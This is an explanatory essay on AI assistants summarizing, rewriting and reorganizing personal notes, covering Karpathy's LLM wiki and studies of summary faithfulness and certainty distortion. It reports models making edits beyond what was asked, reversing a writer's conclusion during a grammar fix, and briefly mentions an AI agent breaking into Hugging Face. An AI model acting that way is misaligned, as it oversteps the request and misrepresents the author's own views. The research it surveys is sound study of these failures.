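# AI Reorganization of Personal Notes and Its Effects on a Person's Thinking

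## What an AI assistant does to a person's notes

AI reorganization of personal notes is the use of an AI assistant to change the form or arrangement of notes a person keeps for private use, such as diary entries, reading notes, saved articles and unfinished ideas. The assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and edit text. They summarize, rewrite, sort, link and merge notes, sometimes with little review by the person who wrote them. Dan Shipper's essay on GPT-3, *The End of Organizing* (Every, 2023), opens with the claim that people had probably wasted all the time they spent organizing notes, because models would soon do it for them. By 2026, some people were having a model do all of their organizing.

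What that does to a person's thinking depends partly on what the notes were for.

### Why people keep notes

Shipper describes note-taking as a relationship with a future version of oneself, and argues that organizing notes is hard because people write things down before they know how they will use them. Someone might use a line from a book to write an essay, make a decision or cheer up a friend, and no single folder suits all of these uses. Old notes are also hard to read because people have to recall when and why they wrote them before the notes make sense.

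*How People Manage Knowledge in their "Second Brains"* (Ferreira, Segura and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven computer scientists who use Obsidian, an app for linked text notes. How they expected to look for a note later influenced how they filed it. One participant let new notes pile up in an inbox folder, sorted them about once a week, and added tags for "future me". The paper also gives the example of a reader who comes across a concept he has seen before but cannot recall, writes the idea down in his own words, and tags the note so that he can find it again.

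That reader learned by making the note and later had it to consult. Education researchers call the first benefit *encoding* and the second *storage*. In *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement*, Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) report that students who review their notes tend to do better than students who take notes but never look at them again, and infer that the main benefit comes from review. But those are college students facing a test on a lecture. A person with ten years of notes has no test and may never reopen most of them, so review may not be the main benefit for that person, though the distinction between encoding and storage still applies.

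Any reorganization changes storage, since the person will later consult something other than what they wrote. It changes encoding only when the assistant does work the person would otherwise have done. How much learning the person loses as a result is a separate question with its own evidence.

### The five operations

Take an invented case. Over one spring, someone writes three notes about sleep:

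- "Slept badly again. Late run? That's three bad nights out of four."
- "Late run, slept fine. So not the runs?? Though I skipped coffee."
- "Evening exercise keeps some people awake (article Ana sent)."

To summarize notes, the assistant has to choose what matters without knowing what the person will want them for. "Late runs may be disturbing my sleep" is a fair summary of the three notes, but it leaves out the coffee, which would be the one useful detail if coffee turned out to be the cause. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried automatic summaries of saved articles in 2023 and complained in *Why note-taking apps don't make us smarter* that AI summaries often missed important details and context. Models are far better now, but they still have to choose what to leave out.

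Rewriting is meant to change a note's wording but keep its content, so the assistant has to decide which features of the wording carry meaning and which are only roughness. A tidy version of the second note might read "Late runs do not affect my sleep." This version drops the two question marks, which showed how unsure the person was but looked like sloppy punctuation.

Sorting loose notes means choosing categories and then assigning each note to them with labels or folders. *NoteBar* (Wisoff, Tang and Fang, 2025) describes a tool that assigns notes to several categories with the help of a "persona", a profile of the user. Its test data cover 3,173 notes and 16 personality types. Sorting by subject would put all three sleep notes under Health. One person Ferreira and colleagues interviewed instead used tags such as evidence, conclusion and definition, which mark a note's role in an argument.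 Under that scheme, the first two sleep notes are evidence, and the person has no conclusion yet.

Linking connects related notes in a collection. The assistant decides which notes are related enough to link, often after software has narrowed the candidates using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. To compare two notes, the software treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows' directions match. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, while 0 means they are at right angles and the software treats the notes as unrelated.

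Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the first sleep note is (4, 3), the note on Ana's article is (3, 4), and a reminder to renew the car insurance is (−3, 4). Each arrow has length 5, because √(4² + 3²) = 5. Then:

- sleep note and article: (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- sleep note and insurance: (4×(−3) + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0/25 = 0

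If someone sets a program to link anything that scores above 0.8, it would link the sleep note to the article and leave the insurance note unlinked. Contradictory notes, such as "late runs ruin my sleep" and "late runs don't affect my sleep", would probably also score high because they share a subject. A user called distorx, who keeps about 7,500 notes on a computer network, describes a similar setup in a comment under Andrej Karpathy's *LLM Wiki* (2026). It stores 1,024 numbers per note and uses the cosine to flag both near-duplicates and possible contradictions. The score alone cannot distinguish between the two, so a person or a model has to read both notes.

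Merging combines several notes into one. The assistant must decide which statements make the same claim and what to do when statements conflict. *Beyond Memory* (2026) contrasts a design that overwrites outdated claims with its own system, which keeps them in place. Overwriting could make the sleep notes cleaner but leave no trace that the person ever suspected the runs. Keeping the old claims makes the page messier but shows that the person changed their mind.

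### Karpathy's LLM wiki

In April 2026 Karpathy, an AI researcher with a large following, published a short plan for having a model do all of this continuously. A user pastes the plan into an agent (an LLM that can read and edit files), which works out the details.

Most tools that answer questions about a person's own documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a question comes in, the software finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. Karpathy objects that nothing accumulates this way. If a question draws on five documents, the model has to piece them together again each time. In the LLM wiki, the model combines a document with the existing notes when it arrives, and saves the result.

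The design has three layers. The bottom layer is the raw sources, such as articles, papers and images, which the model reads but never changes. The next layer up is the wiki, a folder of linked text pages, including summaries, pages on people and concepts, comparisons and an overview. The model writes these pages for the person to read. The third layer is the schema, an instruction file that sets out the wiki's structure and the procedures the model should follow. The person and the model revise the schema together as they go.

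Three routines keep the wiki running:

- **Ingest.** The person adds a source. The model reads it, discusses the main points with the person, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises the other pages that the source bears on, and adds an entry to a log. One source may touch 10 to 15 pages.
- **Query.** The person asks a question. The model finds the relevant pages through the index and answers with citations. A good answer can go back into the wiki as a new page.
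- **Lint.** The name is a programmers' word for an automatic check. From time to time the model looks for contradictions, outdated claims, pages that nothing links to, and missing pages or links.

Karpathy defends the design by arguing that the tedious part of keeping a knowledge base is the bookkeeping, not the reading or thinking. He says people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, while a model does not get bored and can change 15 files in one pass. The person still picks the material, steers the inquiry and works out "what it all means".

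The weak point is what counts as "bookkeeping". Karpathy's list includes updating cross-references, which is clerical, but also noting when new data contradict old claims, which can take judgment. An example is deciding whether the second sleep note contradicts the first or adds a condition about coffee. One commenter on the plan, hmbseaotter, has the model grade each contradiction it finds. Serious ones halt the process until hmbseaotter resolves them by hand and writes down the reason, which puts part of the bookkeeping back in the user's hands. Another commenter, lidorshimoni, worries that constant rewriting will lose the original nuance.

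Shah (2026), in *Everyone Should Have a Personal AI Wiki*, counts more of the work as upkeep. Shah used to favor the zettelkasten, a method in which each note holds one idea, in the keeper's own words, with links to other notes. Shah now calls the upkeep tedious and includes writing every note by hand in it. But putting an idea into one's own words is encoding, so a person who stops doing it also gives up whatever learning came from it.

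*Karpathy's One Text Note* (Rathi, 2025) quotes Karpathy's description of his earlier habit of keeping a single long note, with new thoughts added at the top and old ones sinking. Now and then he scrolled down, copied whatever still deserved attention back to the top, and merged or grouped notes that seemed related. An LLM wiki does some of the same work, but it lets a person skip rereading old thoughts, which Karpathy's method required.

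Most of Karpathy's examples concern research, books and business, but the first on his list is filing journal entries, articles and podcast notes to build up a structured picture of oneself over time. An error in a page about a journal gives the reader a false account of themselves rather than of somebody else. The raw layer keeps the original entry unchanged, but this helps only someone who goes back to it. *Farzapedia* describes one such project, in which a developer named Farza had a model turn 2,500 entries from a diary, a notes app and text messages into 400 linked articles, meant for an AI agent to read rather than for Farza.

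Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries, check the updates and tell the model what to emphasize, though he says that others could add many at once with less supervision. His approach does not fit well with his claim that maintenance takes almost no effort. Checking 10 or 15 changed pages for every new source is work, so the people who skip the checks save the most effort.

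### One user's experience, and an older doubt

*An LLM wiki changed how I work* (Newton, 2026) is the fullest account from a working user. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude build the wiki and seeded it with the entire Platformer archive, going back to 2020. Claude pulled out the people, companies and concepts and wrote a page for each. The page on Meta is more than 12,000 words long. Each morning Newton saves a selection of news stories, and a script integrates them into the wiki, which has more than 1,440 pages.

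Newton found the wiki the most useful thing he tried all year for desk work. While covering a complicated story about an AI agent that broke into the company Hugging Face, he reread the wiki's page on it before writing or going on a podcast, and opened the original sources to check that a model hadn't invented anything he was about to say. He also gets leads from the wiki. He pitched a podcast segment on AI and Congress after a wiki page gathered several recent stories on the subject.

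The wiki also needs almost constant maintenance, because scripts break and pages grow too long and have to be compacted. Claude's compressed prose was so hard to read that Newton had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite much of the system in something closer to news-agency style, so parts of the wiki are one model's rewrite of another model's digest. All this is one journalist's report after just over a month, and the wiki was seeded with finished, published writing, whereas private notes are rougher and unedited.

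Newton's account is interesting because he used to doubt that note systems help people think at all. In the 2023 Platformer essay, he describes using Roam Research, an app for densely linked notes, to gather links around ideas he wanted to explore. He revisited them a few times a week, but the insights he was waiting for never came. He concluded that thinking takes place in the brain, often while a person stares into space, and is hard to automate.

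Gwern's essay *'Tools For Thought' Failure* (2024) starts from the same disappointment but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. Gwern argues that note systems turn their users into secretaries and archivists and do little to help them think, except for the few who write enough to draw on a large store of notes. Gwern wants software to do some of the thinking by pointing out connections on its own and suggesting edits for users to approve in batches, much as people accept corrections from a spellchecker.

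The two disagree about whether tending notes is a chore or part of thinking. If it is only a chore, a model should take it over. But if people work out what they believe while they sort and reword, a model that does the sorting takes away some of that thinking. Newton's happy month with the wiki doesn't settle this. He reports that it helped him recall things and find leads, not that it produced the insights he once waited for, and the 2023 essay already predicted that AI would be good at remembering.

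### Four meanings of "helped"

When someone says that an assistant helped with their notes, they may be making any of four claims:

- They find things faster: they reach the right note or source in less time.
- They understand more: they can explain the subject with the notes closed.
- They reason better: their conclusions and decisions hold up better.
- Their own ideas are intact: the notes still express what they thought, with the doubts they had.

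These effects don't always occur together. A person might find a merged page on sleep in two seconds and learn nothing from it. The page might still lead to a better decision, because the coffee remark now appears beside the article. It might also include a conclusion wrongly attributed to the person.

Measurements so far mostly concern finding information. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) compared a model-written wiki with ordinary retrieval in a single small run of 59 questions. The wiki gave better answers, and its lead was about three times larger on questions that needed several pages than on simple lookups. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) made a similar comparison on 24 research papers and lists loss of fidelity to the source as a possible drawback of rewriting. Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained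 Wiki Knowledge Bases*, summarizes an earlier comparison in which the wiki was better at combining papers but used about 21 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. A method that split each question into parts before retrieving achieved most of the wiki's advantage at lower cost. Cochran's own experiment is more relevant to personal notes because it used a real personal knowledge base of 709 pages. It compared ways for a model to reach the pages, and the best cut the cost of an answer by about a third or more with no clear overall loss of quality.

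All of these results come from grading answers that a model wrote. They are good evidence that a model can find and combine material in a wiki, but they don't measure what the wiki's owner understands or how well that person reasons. Newton's story leads are only a hint of better reasoning. His case can tell us little about whether his ideas stayed intact, because his old columns are still on Platformer in their original wording, while a diary entry has no second copy unless its author keeps one.

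## What summaries keep, drop and add

A summary of someone's notes can go wrong by stating something the notes don't support, or by leaving out something they contain. Researchers measure the two failures separately, usually by breaking the summary and its source into single claims. This is harder with notes than with articles. For example, "Slept badly again. Late run?" contains one clear claim, an implication that it has happened before, and a question that is barely a claim.

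### Counting claims

*Faithfulness* is the number of claims in the summary that the source supports, divided by all the claims in the summary. *Coverage* is the number of source claims that survive in the summary, divided by all the claims in the source. Suppose a set of notes makes 20 claims and its summary makes 10. The notes support nine of the ten, and each of those nine matches a different claim in the notes. Then:

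- faithfulness = 9/10 = 0.90
- coverage = 9/20 = 0.45

So the model added one claim and dropped 11. Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because a summary has to leave things out. But which claims it drops matters a great deal, and plain coverage gives every claim equal weight.

The note-taker can correct for this by giving each claim a weight. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the claims the summary keeps divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose the note-taker gives two important claims a weight of 10 each and the other 18 a weight of 1, for a total of 38. If a summary keeps nine claims, including both important ones, its weighted coverage is (2×10 + 7×1)/38 = 27/38, or about 0.71. If it keeps nine claims but neither important one, its weighted coverage is 9/38, or about 0.24. Faithfulness is 0.90 and plain coverage is 0.45 in both cases, even though the second summary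 omits the main claims in the notes.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder version of this weighting. It listed the key facts in 150 documents from six fields and measured the share that each summary preserved, so in effect a key fact had a weight of 1 and everything else had 0. In English, three older proprietary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) left out far more than they made up, averaging 87% on faithfulness but only 52.5% on key facts.

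The key information varied by field. In a meeting it was decisions and proposals, and in a booking conversation it was prices and times. The researchers drew these categories from summaries people had already written. Nobody has such a list for a diary, and what its author considers important can change later, as it might with the coffee remark in the sleep notes.

### How software checks a summary

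Counting claims by hand is slow, so researchers often leave it to software. A typical checker works in three steps:

1. It splits the summary into claims or, more crudely, into sentences.
2. It passes each one, along with the source, to an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The model estimates how likely it is that the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
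3. It counts the claims that score above some threshold and divides by the total.

To measure coverage, the checker does the reverse and tests whether the summary entails each claim in the source.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) reports running a checker of this kind, sentence by sentence and with a threshold of 0.5, on 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One person also scored 51 outputs by hand on six kinds of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for none. The worst score, 1.55, was for claims that went beyond the trial data, even though the prompts had forbidden outside information. That score is only a rough guide because it comes from a single annotator.

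Each step can fail. Splitting, for example, can separate a claim from its condition. The second sleep note says both "Late run, slept fine" and "I skipped coffee." A summary that repeated only the first statement would be faithful to the note but would omit the condition.

The reliability of the entailment step depends heavily on the model. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared automatic scores with human judgments of 120 short hotel blurbs. Scores from an older entailment model had a correlation of 0.08 with the human judgments, which is close to useless, while those from a newer one reached 0.67. Counting shared words reached 0.63, although this method can easily miss a "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning. One score based on embeddings reached only 0.12, because embeddings mainly capture topic, and a false detail about a hotel doesn't change the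 topic.

A simpler method is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful. One prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) has the model explain its reasoning and then choose one of five answers, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". Such judges can be badly calibrated. On the hotel blurbs, GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Min and colleagues also found that models were biased when assessing their own summaries.

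People also make mistakes when they check text for errors. Schmidtová and colleagues hired crowdworkers to mark errors, and only 24% of them passed the attention checks. In-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked errors and found that slightly over half were not errors.

### Broader claims and missing caveats

A summary can also mislead without inventing any facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals. They looked for three ways a summary can overgeneralize a conclusion. A model may drop a quantifier, so that a result about some people becomes a result about people in general. It may change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into advice. One trial found that a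 diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, but a model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Six of the ten models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusion in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models did so in about zero to 20% of cases, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries by medical experts.

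This test is strict because it counts even a change of tense as a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true. All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Two studies suggest that later models also overgeneralize, but the evidence is less direct because neither result comes from summarizing. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified generalizations for reporting science, while human respondents clearly disliked them. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 acknowledged that no randomized trials supported a shoulder operation, yet answered "yes" instead of "no evidence" when asked whether it worked.

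Private notes may be more exposed to this problem than abstracts are. More than half of the 200 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so a model had less room to broaden them. A diary is mostly about single occasions in the past. "Late run, slept fine" covers one night, and "late runs don't affect my sleep" covers every night. (The related problem of certainty distortion, a change in how confidently a claim is expressed, shows up most clearly in rewriting.)

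Leaving out a caveat can also change what a reader decides. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compress 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls to 4–5% of their length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged the company's outlook as bearish, neutral or bullish. The summary changed the judgment for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of this was noise, since a model does not always reach the same judgment twice, but rereading the original changed the judgment only 7.0% of the time for filings and 5.7% for calls.

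To find out why, the researchers sorted the facts in the filings into headline results, context that qualified them, and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Putting the missing context back into summaries that had flipped the verdict restored the original verdict for 37% of the filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it for only 16% to 19%.

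When the researchers asked the model to keep the caveats and comparisons that a reader needs to interpret each point, the share of changed verdicts for filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. This instruction may have helped because it is more specific than "avoid inaccuracies". A summary can even improve on its source. In a commercial forecasting product, Lee and colleagues had an agent check summaries by different models against the original and keep the best supported one. Forecasts from those summaries tracked actual returns 8.3% better than forecasts from the full documents.

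Models made these decisions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a person would be misled. A human reader can fill in a missing caveat from memory when the notes are from last week, but when the notes are six years old, the reader depends on the summary almost as much as the models did.

### When the notes disagree

Notes that span several years will contradict each other, and a summary can either show those contradictions or hide them. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in which summaries smoothed over disagreement and favored the majority. In their own test on film reviews, the results depended on the model. When prompted to merge all the reviews, GPT-5 scored 6.66 out of 10 for showing where critics disagreed, while a small Llama model scored 1.18.

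The researchers then stopped using the model to merge the reviews. They turned each review into a list of verdicts on aspects such as plot, script and pacing, and calculated the combined verdict that conflicted least with the reviews as a whole. The model only had to put that result into words, and the small Llama's score rose to 6.42. A model judge gave all these scores, but the researchers also inspected summaries for 50 films and saw much the same pattern.

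Stronger models still show some bias against minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test with 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life. Each participant said whether their opinion differed from most people's. Every model represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and by about 0.02 for the AI question. These gaps are small, and the scoring model used to measure them had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings. But randomly chosen groups of opinions showed almost no gap.

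People who described themselves as in the minority did not necessarily hold unusual views. Many wrote things like "I'm not sure", and the researchers suspect that models overlook opinions expressed with less confidence. If so, AI summaries of private notes could miss a doubt that appears only once, in half a sentence, among many firmer remarks.

Even so, a person's disagreement with themselves differs from a disagreement among critics because notes are written in order over time. A later note may replace an earlier one or only record a bad mood. A summary that gave both notes equal space would be balanced but might misstate what the person now thinks. Neither experiment tests for that.

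### Is summarization already solved?

Some researchers think the basic problem of summarization is solved. In a 2023 study by Pu and colleagues, people preferred model summaries to human ones, and the researchers concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. More recent medical comparisons give them some support. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarized a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation in up to 300 words, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the experts'. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists rated human summaries only slightly higher overall, and Claude Sonnet's were comparable.

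Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reply that asking people which summary they prefer overall mixes up fluency with content. Their raters compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets, scoring informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, while GPT and Claude scored slightly higher on coherence.

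Liu and colleagues also object to checkers that compare a summary only with its source. Human writers often add true background information, which these checkers count as an error. When the researchers checked claims against outside knowledge instead, human summaries scored higher than the models'. That is a fair way to judge a summary of a news story, but a summary of what someone thinks should be checked only against what they wrote. For example, "Caffeine can delay sleep" is true, but it doesn't belong in a summary of a person's views if they never wrote it.

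Liu and colleagues make the more convincing argument about content, at least for the models they tested, and labs have released stronger models since. But the comparison with expert writers matters less for private notes, because hardly anyone has an expert to summarize their diary. Realistically, they would otherwise reread the notes or leave them alone. A summary slightly worse than an expert's could still be very useful for finding an old entry, but using it to replace the entry could be much less safe.

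### Notes that only the author can judge

Every measure so far treats the source text as complete, but private notes often leave part of their meaning unwritten. If a summary turns "Late run?" into "you suspected that running late in the evening was keeping you awake", a strict checker may call that unsupported, although it is probably what the person meant. The question mark could also mean that the person couldn't remember whether they had gone running. The note doesn't contain enough information to tell which reading is right, and only its author might know.

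In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that how much context an AI summary removes matters less than whether a reader can recover it, and that AI tools for scientific literature should report both. This proposal is sensible but harder to apply to personal notes. Readers can recover much of the missing context by following a link to the original paper, but if the original is a note that says only "Late run?", the rest depends on the writer's memory.

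In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had nine experienced fiction writers judge summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories. The writers scored summaries by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 from 1 to 4. They gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Many of the mistakes concerned what characters did or felt. One summary described a character's relationship with their mother as difficult, when in the story the two were close and the difficulty was that the mother had nearly died of cancer.

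Automatic checkers missed most of this. Claude, acting as judge, gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. A claim-by-claim checker gave all three models an average of 0.99, even though the writers thought Llama was far worse than the other two.

Some writers were also impressed. One wrote that a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". That analysis might count as an unsupported addition by the definition above, but the writer welcomed it. A writer's opinion of a summary can therefore combine whether it matches what they meant with whether they like it. Researchers studying private notes would have to ask about each separately.

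The three models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The design is still worth copying, and later work has come close to it but not matched it. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each wrote down an opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. But the models had summarized other people's opinions, so nobody judged a summary of their own words. Even Subbiah and colleagues used finished stories, which the writers had meant other people to understand.

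## How rewriting changes meaning, confidence and voice

Errors are easier to spot in a rewrite than in a summary, because a rewrite is supposed to keep the text's content. A rewrite that changes a claim, or states it more firmly, has failed unless the author wanted the change. The evidence comes from essays, scientific and medical sentences, opinion pieces and personal stories, some of which resemble private notes much more than others.

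### Essays written and edited with AI

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 said the model had produced less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with this. The other 27 had it write much more.

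GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative difference, so it could mean about 68 neutral essays in 100 compared with 40. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as the control group. People who used the model only for information or advice gave ratings similar to the control group's, and their essays were about as varied.

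Access to the model was randomized, but the heavy users chose to use it heavily, so the comparison behind the 68.9% is not randomized. Someone with no strong view about money may be more likely both to write a neutral essay and to let a model write it. The judge is another weakness, because an essay arguing that money helps up to a point could reasonably count as neutral or as a yes. The trial does show that people who hand over much of the writing feel the result is not in their voice, but it is weaker evidence that the model changed what they would have argued.

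The second study is closer to reorganizing notes because it starts with text people had already written. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used five instructions: revise generally, edit minimally, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it.

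The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, whereas the students' revisions moved them in many directions. The models also replaced many more words. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps".

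Mistakes like that are serious, but the averages for light editing are less alarming than they first appear, because the prompt for "minimal" edits actually requested a full rewrite. Its wording, given in the appendix, was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". The grammar prompt asked only for grammar edits, and it changed the essays far less. When the models did not see the expert's feedback, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the embeddings by 0.051, compared with 0.240 for its "minimal" edits. For Gemini the figures were 0.039 and 0.347. Measured with a second embedding model, adding the feedback roughly tripled the effect of GPT-5 mini's grammar edits, which is unsurprising because the feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording.

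Models make some unnecessary edits even when the request is plain. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked to correct grammar, with no limit on their edits, routinely mix necessary fixes with changes that are matters of taste.

Embeddings also can't show how much of a shift is a change in meaning, because they respond to style as well. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) used the same embedding model on rewritten personal stories, found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 with the originals, and concluded that the content had largely survived. Abdulhai and colleagues treated embedding shifts as evidence that meaning had changed. Their examples of altered conclusions are more convincing than the embedding distances, but they can't show how often rewriting alters conclusions.

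A third study by Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-written peer reviews stressed different strengths and weaknesses than human-written ones did. The study had no human drafts to compare the AI-written reviews with, so it provides little evidence about rewriting.

Models can also make opinions sound stronger. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote short arguments on 112 debate topics, each from one of five positions ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The same model then read each argument and judged its position without seeing the original one. GPT-5.4 correctly identified "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time, but identified plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time, usually judging it to be strong agreement. Some of this shift came from how the model read the arguments rather than how it wrote them. On one topic, nine human readers did not see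 the stronger disagreement that GPT-5.4 saw in moderate arguments. The models also started with only a position, so the result applies best to an assistant that expands a brief opinion into a paragraph.

### How "may" becomes "is"

A rewrite can keep every fact and still sound too sure. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this problem, certainty distortion, in rewrites that were meant to preserve meaning. If c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is:

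δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain and negative when it sounds less certain. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ.

Nobody can read c directly off a page. Older software that scored one text at a time also missed small increases, often giving a sentence nearly full marks both before and after someone added a word like "strongly". Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare texts in pairs:

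1. The judge sees the original and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, without knowing which is which.
2. It chooses one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", for which text sounds more certain.
3. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie. If they differ only in strength, the weaker answer counts.

To validate the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. So the judge tracks general opinion at least as well as one person does. But because people disagree so much, a distortion rate of 40% does not mean that every reader would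 notice a change in 40 rewrites out of 100.

Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Their average distortion rates ranged from 30.0% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49.4% for Llama 3.3. Rewriting findings as newspaper copy produced rates as high as 75.3%, but even simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences. In one radiology report, the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", which a model rewrote as "The heart is a normal size." The rewrite omits both the caution and the detail that the heart was at the upper end of normal.

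Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the medical ones. Four of the five models still made 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences sound more certain. This is worrying for private notes, which are often full of guesses.

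Distortion was less common in whole documents, affecting 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in full radiology reports. But the researchers had not checked that version of the measure against human judgments.

Paraphrasing the same text repeatedly can make it sound increasingly certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% did after five, with each round starting from the previous output. The share that sounded less certain barely changed. Scientific sentences changed mainly in the first round. The medical sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, which may have left more for later rounds to remove.

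Larger models did not consistently distort less. On newspaper rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7% of sentences and Haiku 74.8%, but full-size GPT-5.4 distorted slightly more than nano (46.1% against 44.3%). On medical paraphrasing, the rates were 27.4% for Opus and 29.1% for Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate on that task, 11.1%, but it was also the judge. A separate classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, so the judge's bias toward its own output probably does not explain the result.

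Later models can also edit too much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on repairing computer code, where researchers know the smallest change that would fix the bug. GPT-5.5 often fixed the bug but made over four times as much unnecessary change as Opus 4.7. Code is very different from a diary, but the gap suggests that the amount of unnecessary editing depends partly on which model someone uses. Labs have since released stronger models, which need their own tests on prose.

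### Personal stories

The stories in van Nuenen's study resemble diary entries more than the other texts do. They are 300 first-person accounts, averaging 244 words, from online posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice, and just rewrite it.

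Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. Given a general instruction to improve the stories, all three models changed each feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one account of a breakup, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds calmer. Asking the models only to "rewrite" had about the same effect as asking them to "improve".

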